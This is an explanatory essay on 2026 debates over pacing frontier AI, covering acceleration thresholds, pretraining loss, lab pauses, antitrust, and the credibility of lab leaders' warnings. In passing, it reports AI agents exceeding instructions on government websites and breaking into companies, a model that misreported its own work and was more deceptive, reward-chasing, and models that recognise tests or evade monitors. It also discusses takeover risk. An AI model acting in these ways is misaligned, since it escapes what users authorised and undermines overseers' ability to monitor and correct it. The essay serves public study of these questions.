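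*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's assessment changed across its filings for the sale of shares. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It was judging by how fast its models were improving in general and by the abilities it expected later ones to have, not by what current models had shown. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about the trend across models, not Mythos 5.2 alone.

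Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations thought it probably had not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that after METR's wider study in November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

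Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already done. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company that declares a threshold met against its own commercial interest deserves some trust, but outsiders would have no better way to check the claim if it one day declared a threshold unmet.

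Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work, having AI search the logs for trouble, and getting outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop.

### Why computing power is a poor trigger

Lawmakers need a simple way to define frontier models, and most laws use the amount of computing power used in training. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. This measure is attractive because a company knows the amount before training starts.

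Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains why a threshold on training compute no longer works. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the post by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above that threshold, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Computing power still matters a great deal, but companies use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

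Since June, Anthropic has wanted the legal line lowered to 10^25. That would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. The size of a run also doesn't reliably grow from one model to the next. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

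Pachocki had proposed using pretraining loss instead. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, he disclosed its models' losses since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor models well enough.

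This is the most honest use of a forecast in any of these plans, because nobody has to guess the dangerous ability first. It is also urgent, because OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November, down from 0.761 for GPT‑6.2 Astra, and another drop of that size would bring it to the edge of the proposed window. But the loss at which an ability appears is known only in hindsight, and the window is extrapolated from a handful of models.

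### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own curve in reply. He mainly objects to using it as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902. On the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

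He also expects companies to distort a measure that is used to limit them. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its product, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining in a way that later training makes up for. To look less capable on tests of finished models, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

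His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flawed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he cites automated tests for misaligned behavior on four Claude models given the same later training. Scores improved with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. He admits this is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested.

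Four models are too few to show that bigger pretraining makes a model safer, and Kaplan had an interest in that conclusion because Anthropic was about to pretrain its next model. His first objection is much stronger, because it rests on OpenAI's own figures and Pachocki had conceded the point. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) adds that the loss also depends on the data and on how text is split into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. He still finds the measure highly useful and quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers it much better than computing power alone.

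Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. The main one is an index of finished models' abilities, such as Epoch's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and test questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

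where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a point better succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Because everything is on one scale, researchers can score a model that has taken only some of the tests and replace old tests as they become too easy. They still need new ones hard enough to tell the best models apart, which Kinniment and colleagues find increasingly difficult.

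He would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still do. Anthropic had already begun to publish such figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and took part in more than 90 per cent of it. The first figure is more useful because it would rise towards 100 as people lost control of the process, while the second is already too high to rise much further.

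Outside evaluators working inside the company would check the results, and they could test its strongest internal models. Kaplan also favors a short wait before a company uses a new model for research on the next one. An index score is available only after reinforcement learning, when the potentially dangerous model already exists, so without the wait, a warning could come after the model had started that research.

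The last item on his list is a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. Pachocki worries that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan grants that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he replies that the monitoring models can improve at the same rate. That may hold for catching a particular misdeed, such as tampering with a test, but tests of evasion also become less reliable with newer models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that looked real to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. A company would therefore also need to forecast how soon the next model will recognize its tests.

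## What have the labs slowed or held back because of these worries?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training, kept new models from the public and put more people or computing power into safety. The pause lengths they have stated have been a matter of weeks, and neither company has stopped all its research.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let the work resume in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back the largest reinforcement learning run it had planned until smaller runs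 gave more evidence that the models behaved well.

The statement gives two reasons for the pause: the attack and early signs that the Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and its Preparedness Framework had committed it to do so once a model reached that level. The company was therefore partly keeping a promise it had made before it knew what it would have to give up, which is a reason to write thresholds down early.

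Customers hardly noticed the pause. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai. Much of the work on Astra was still suspended on 19 August, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), but GPT‑6 Astra came out on 3 September.

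The new monitoring may be a bigger burden on OpenAI in the long run than the two weeks were. Before the attack, the company concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Now detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it watches.

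OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

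Three days later, the company held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized and telling them what work it had done (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive.

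This decision is unusual because the problem was the model's tendency to misreport its own work, which doesn't fit any of the dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. The commercial loss was probably small, since OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra in November.

### What Anthropic delayed

In mid-August, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September, Anthropic too had paused some training, after the UK AI Security Institute tested its models, Fortune reported.

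Anthropic's biggest announced step came on 30 November, when Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company had not made satisfactory progress on safety by January.

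The company has already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It has also built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. The staff moves could slow the company for longer than the delay does, because people who used to improve the models' abilities will still be doing other work after January.

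Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its restriction in April applied only to one model, Mythos Preview. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

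Outsiders can't easily confirm that a lab has really paused for safety. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. 刘 quotes Chinese readers who raised the same doubt about OpenAI in August, pointing out that a safety pause looks the same from outside as a training run that is going badly.

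### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs have mostly disclosed incidents or commented on their rivals' plans. The disclosures help others judge the danger but don't slow anything down. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

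Zuckerberg has described a delay to Meta's Muse agent, which would count as holding back a product. Legg and Musk have spoken favorably of Amodei's plan, but their remarks don't commit their labs to giving up any particular training run.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators embedded in the company ongoing access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

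Amodei calls independent evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could, for example, check whether a company that has announced a pause is still running the training job. They would also examine how a company trains its models and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators access and has since begun working with them. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Altman also supported giving them access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

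Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers this an excellent commitment from both companies but says they have not fully kept it. They let evaluators in but don't treat them like employees, because even a company that has done nothing wrong has trade secrets to protect. After METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the company redacted much of the evidence from the published report. An evaluator who sees everything but can publish little can still warn the company, but can't reassure the public.

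In November Amodei outlined a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued for harm they cause.

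It is hard to write rules that a reluctant company can't satisfy only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to, and says that Anthropic has written one document to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. Government testing could help, but someone still has to decide what result is bad enough to stop a model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). But he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than rely on capability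 thresholds.

### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The proposal also asks companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can monitor the model well enough.

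They would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely words. This follows Pachocki's proposal of the previous week, and Kaplan's objection that pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds also applies here. The two founders partly address this by saying that companies should use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

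Altman and Brockman's proposed limit on AI capability relative to people goes further than anything in Amodei's five principles. Under Amodei's plan, a company with good enough safeguards could in principle build a model of any ability. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they would hold back some models that pass every safety test. But they give no figure for the limit and leave society to set it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The limit currently rules out nothing that OpenAI is known to be planning.

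### How a waiting period slows the loop

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company's researchers would keep using the older model and could test the new one.

In the earlier example, each new model doubles the speed of research, and a model takes 12 months of work at the original speed. A company that has just finished a model will finish the next three after 6, 9 and 10.5 months if it uses each new model at once. If it waits three months before using each one, it will finish them after 7.5, 12 and 15 months. The delays add up, so the third model arrives four and a half months later.

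As long as building a model takes longer than the wait, each wait adds

delay = W × (1 − 1/g)

where W is the length of the wait and g is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If g is 2, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If the new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, it costs 15. The wait therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when the danger of a runaway process is greatest.

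It would also rule out the extreme case in which an unlimited number of ever shorter model generations fit inside two years. Research speed would always depend on models at least 90 days old, so a sudden leap could not speed up further research until the wait was over. Progress could still become very fast if the older models were already good enough.

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI development to estimate the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait. If the wait began in January 2027, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. He also says the estimates are generous because they apply the wait to every incremental improvement. A company that made many small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly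 greater", could avoid most of the delay.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modeled the same delay, assuming that Anthropic's other research continued, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

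Amodei estimates how much of its lead Anthropic might give up, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous AI will exist. Much of the difference comes from research during the delay. Researchers keep finding better methods, so the run that starts in January will use improvements that a run in November would have missed. Kaplan's finding that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability is consistent with this.

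The formula for the waiting period offers a rough check. A six-week delay sets research back 2 to 3 days if the delayed model would have made research only about 5 to 8 per cent faster than the company's existing models do, and three weeks if it would have doubled the speed. The smaller estimate looks closer to the truth for a single model, but the project's result depends on how much a new round of pretraining would speed up research, which nobody outside Anthropic knows.

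A short wait that a company repeats can matter more than a longer one-time delay. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait until AI could do most of this work, it would postpone the automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and nearly all white-collar work by about four. By the formula, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over two days when the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, so six such models would add up to two weeks.

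The delay can do more than add calendar time, though. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit lasts for as long as the model is worth stealing. Better alignment would also have a lasting benefit, provided that the improvements keep up with a January model that will probably be more capable than the November one. On the evidence so far, the delay is a serious sacrifice for Anthropic and a reasonable way to prepare one model, but it gives society very little extra time.

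### Rivals and China

OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that the joint slowdown Altman had raised with staff earlier that month could be hard to agree on.

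In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gives a reason a worried company might keep going. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if they build powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes the world more dangerous, even if everyone stopping together would make it safer. This argument is weak because every lab can see itself as the careful one. It also assumes that one company's pause has no effect on the others, while Amodei's theory is that companies copy a rival's good practices.

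Investors seem to discourage delays less than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

China is the main reason Amodei gives for rejecting a full stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. In September he wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but the United States can't slow down for that long and keep a lead of 6 to 12 months unless China slows down as well. He wants export controls to hold China back. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is effectively larger, because a Chinese lab that caught up would still have to push the frontier forward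 itself.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the size of the lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. His plan depends on the American government being willing to pause and the Chinese government believing that the United States is serious.

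In September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, and the two countries set up a hotline for reporting incidents. But Trump also told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. For now the companies have to decide for themselves how much to slow down. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic rules may be good, even though its preferred plan puts an international agreement first.

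### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers would then pay more or get less. A company may slow down on its own, and several may slow down at about the same time, but chief executives who privately agree on a pace risk breaking the law. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have done nearly everything so far unilaterally.

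In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination that would help are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

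Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence that the companies agreed to pause, since their pauses differed in date, length and stated reason. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting their rivals. Government rules avoid much of this problem, since a company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its competitors. That helps explain why Amodei's November proposals call for legislation.

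In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies compare test results and warn each other about incidents. An agreement on how long everyone must wait before using a new model is much closer to a limit on output, and the companies would probably still need a law to allow it.

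## How far should the warnings be believed?

A lab leader who warns of catastrophe might be exaggerating for gain, or might believe the warning and be wrong. Leaders' motives and sacrifices help to judge the first possibility, and their forecasts with specific dates help to judge the second. The leaders who warn most loudly seem to mean it, although the warnings also help their companies. Their forecasts of what models would be able to do have been fairly accurate. Nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe, and several well-informed critics think those forecasts understate the danger.

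### What companies gain from frightening people

The simplest objection is that the warnings are marketing. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that telling people a product could end humanity also tells them how powerful it is. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) goes further, arguing that insiders who talk about extinction are really asking society for unprecedented investment in their work, and that this talk distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

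Investors seem untroubled by the warnings. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". So leaders can't claim much credit for risking their investors' displeasure. They were also raising money. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft documents for a stock market listing to US regulators, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

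Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that Chinese and open-source developers are eroding the biggest American companies' lead, and that a slowdown would make it harder for these competitors to catch up.

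Rules can favor a large company even when they apply to everyone. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. But most of Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier developers, and few small companies train frontier models. Among rivals, his rules would most affect Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can afford the tests and audits.

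Burry's argument also has a gap, because a slowdown that bound only American companies would help Chinese challengers. It would protect the leading companies only if something else held China back, such as the export controls Amodei asks for. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto.

Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of the case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf adds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For instance, Amodei asks the government to require tests and audits that the company already does. Karpf expects him to revise the proposals if they ever get in Anthropic's way. This account doesn't require anyone to be lying,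 since a person can sincerely believe something that is very good for his company, and may examine it less closely for that reason.

### What would a purely selfish company do?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Academics may like to think their field is important, and worried people may be more likely to answer the survey, but these researchers don't own the companies whose share prices the warnings are supposed to raise.

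Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom runs a commercial lab, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. LeCun called the idea nonsense while he was working for Meta. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect them to come from LeCun instead. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, also opposes a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. He has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, but a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales.

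Alexander's second reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Amodei co-wrote his paper on AI accidents more than four years before he left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Alberto, who thinks Amodei is "mostly honest", notes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he could impose it on anyone.

People who have left the labs say much the same as those who stayed, and some risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 with no product of his own to sell. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away.

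All this shows that the companies didn't invent the fear. A company with shares to sell may still report it inaccurately, so the next question is which of their actions make no sense for a company that wants only money.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), the Council's president told Amodei that some people would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". Amodei answered that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said it had also paid a team for four years to study what goes on inside models, although the work had no commercial value, and had published the results for competitors to use.

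These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody knew in 2022 how much being first would be worth, so the delay was a smaller sacrifice at the time than it appears in hindsight. The research was cheap by industry standards, and it attracted scientists. Amodei's own "Race to the Top" theory predicts that responsible practices bring a company recruits, and sometimes customers. If he is right, even a selfish company would adopt a fair number of them.

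Other actions are harder to explain by self-interest. OpenAI scrapped GPT‑6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't properly tell users what work it had done, a reason unlikely to impress customers. Amodei wants people to keep the right to sue companies that have complied with an AI law, whereas a company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for protection from lawsuits in return for compliance. Anthropic also let outsiders publish unflattering reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey in the report had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

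Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because its focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". By Karpf's standard, that is what a worried chief executive should do, though Karpf trusts Altman much less than he trusts Amodei. Burry reads the postponement as more marketing. But if selling shares and not selling them both count as signs of greed, no action by a company could count against that theory. A better reason for doubt is that companies also postpone listings when they expect a poor price, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more to Altman.

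The companies' broken or weakened promises are a reason to doubt the warnings. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, "fingers crossed", Anthropic's commitments had held up pretty well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It had promised in 2023 to define the next level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached this one. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had since dropped part of that promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was out of date and that its current one did set thresholds for the next level, though without the detailed warning signs. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it went much further in the same direction.

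Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. That fits the record better than Karpf's account or Amodei's. The leaders believe in the danger and will give up weeks of work and some revenue because of it. They have been much less willing to keep a rule that could force them to stop while competitors continue.

### The forecasts that have come due

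At the same event, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first forecast was due between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

About seven months after Amodei spoke, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that his first forecast had probably not come true even at Anthropic. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged that it was largely true there, but put AI's share of code at most other businesses at about 20 to 40 per cent. Amodei told Patel early that year that it had happened "at least at some places". He and Anthropic later published more modest figures than the forecast. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at over 80 per cent, and Amodei wrote that AI produced "most of the code at major AI companies".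 Anthropic's later figure of over 90 per cent counted research in which Claude took any part, not code.

How wrong Amodei's forecast was depends on whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90 per cent of all the code produced, which was far off. If he meant Anthropic's code, it came true some months late, or nearly did. Amodei complains that people misread him as saying that companies would no longer need 90 per cent of their programmers. He is right, because he said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. But he never said that he was talking only about his own company, so it is generous to judge the forecast by Anthropic's code alone.

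He also said that evening that Anthropic's models might reach AI Safety Level 3 that year, meaning that they could help an unskilled person do things that otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Anthropic switched on the protections for that level ten weeks later because it could no longer rule out the danger. The company's precautions therefore reached that level early, but the model's abilities may not have.

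In his 2023 Senate testimony, he warned that in two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026. Anthropic did come to treat its models as able to give significant help, and no such attack is known to have happened. But in the trial with 153 novices, models from the middle of the period made no significant difference to core laboratory tasks. He was roughly right about what the models would know, but nobody has shown that this knowledge was enough for an unskilled attacker.

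Altman's forecasts have a similar pattern. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did change programming in 2025, but the low share of AI-written code at most businesses a year later suggests that they had not changed much else. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights. That forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture the following May and its successors settled problems that specialists had expected to stay open for years.

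OpenAI also met its target of an automated research intern by September 2026, but the company set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. Legg's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is not due yet, and no single outcome could prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong. Hassabis has usually put AGI five to ten years away, so it will be a long time before his forecast can be tested.

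This is a small sample, and people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones. Still, the leaders have been about right, or slightly late, in predicting what the best models would be able to do, and too early in predicting how quickly the rest of the economy would use them. Amodei described the difference to Patel as two fast curves, one for the models' ability and another, behind it, for their spread through the economy. A large company has to satisfy its lawyers and security staff before it adopts a new tool. Lab leaders work where adoption is fastest, so they can easily overestimate how quickly it will happen elsewhere.

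People should therefore be more skeptical of Amodei's warning that AI could disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years than of his warnings about models' capabilities. His fear of a botnet that takes over the internet in 2027 is partly a forecast of what models will be able to do, and his record on such forecasts is good. But it also assumes that the agents would be badly misaligned, and his record doesn't show whether he can forecast that.

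### Do the leaders make the danger sound too small?

Many specialists think AI is even more dangerous than Amodei says. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns against "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable or, more generally, thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this caricatures the people who are more worried than Amodei. He summed up Amodei's essay as warning that AI might kill everyone while advising people not to say so too plainly or ask for too much sacrifice.

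Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40 per cent, much higher than he thinks Amodei's essay implies. Even if Anthropic led the field by three months and used that time for caution, he would put the risk at perhaps 20 per cent. He thinks a well-used lead of two or three years would lower it substantially, but doesn't expect anyone to get one.

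Greenblatt is more pessimistic than Amodei even though he expects slower progress. He gives only about a 25 per cent chance that what Amodei calls powerful AI arrives within three years, and about 50 per cent within eight, while Amodei thinks it can't be more than a few years away. Greenblatt is more worried about what happens afterwards. He thinks that once AI automates AI research, models might soon become vastly more capable than any human. People could then no longer understand the models' actions well enough to correct them, and methods that work on today's models might fail. He thinks Amodei relies too much on evidence from current models and doesn't engage with this possibility.

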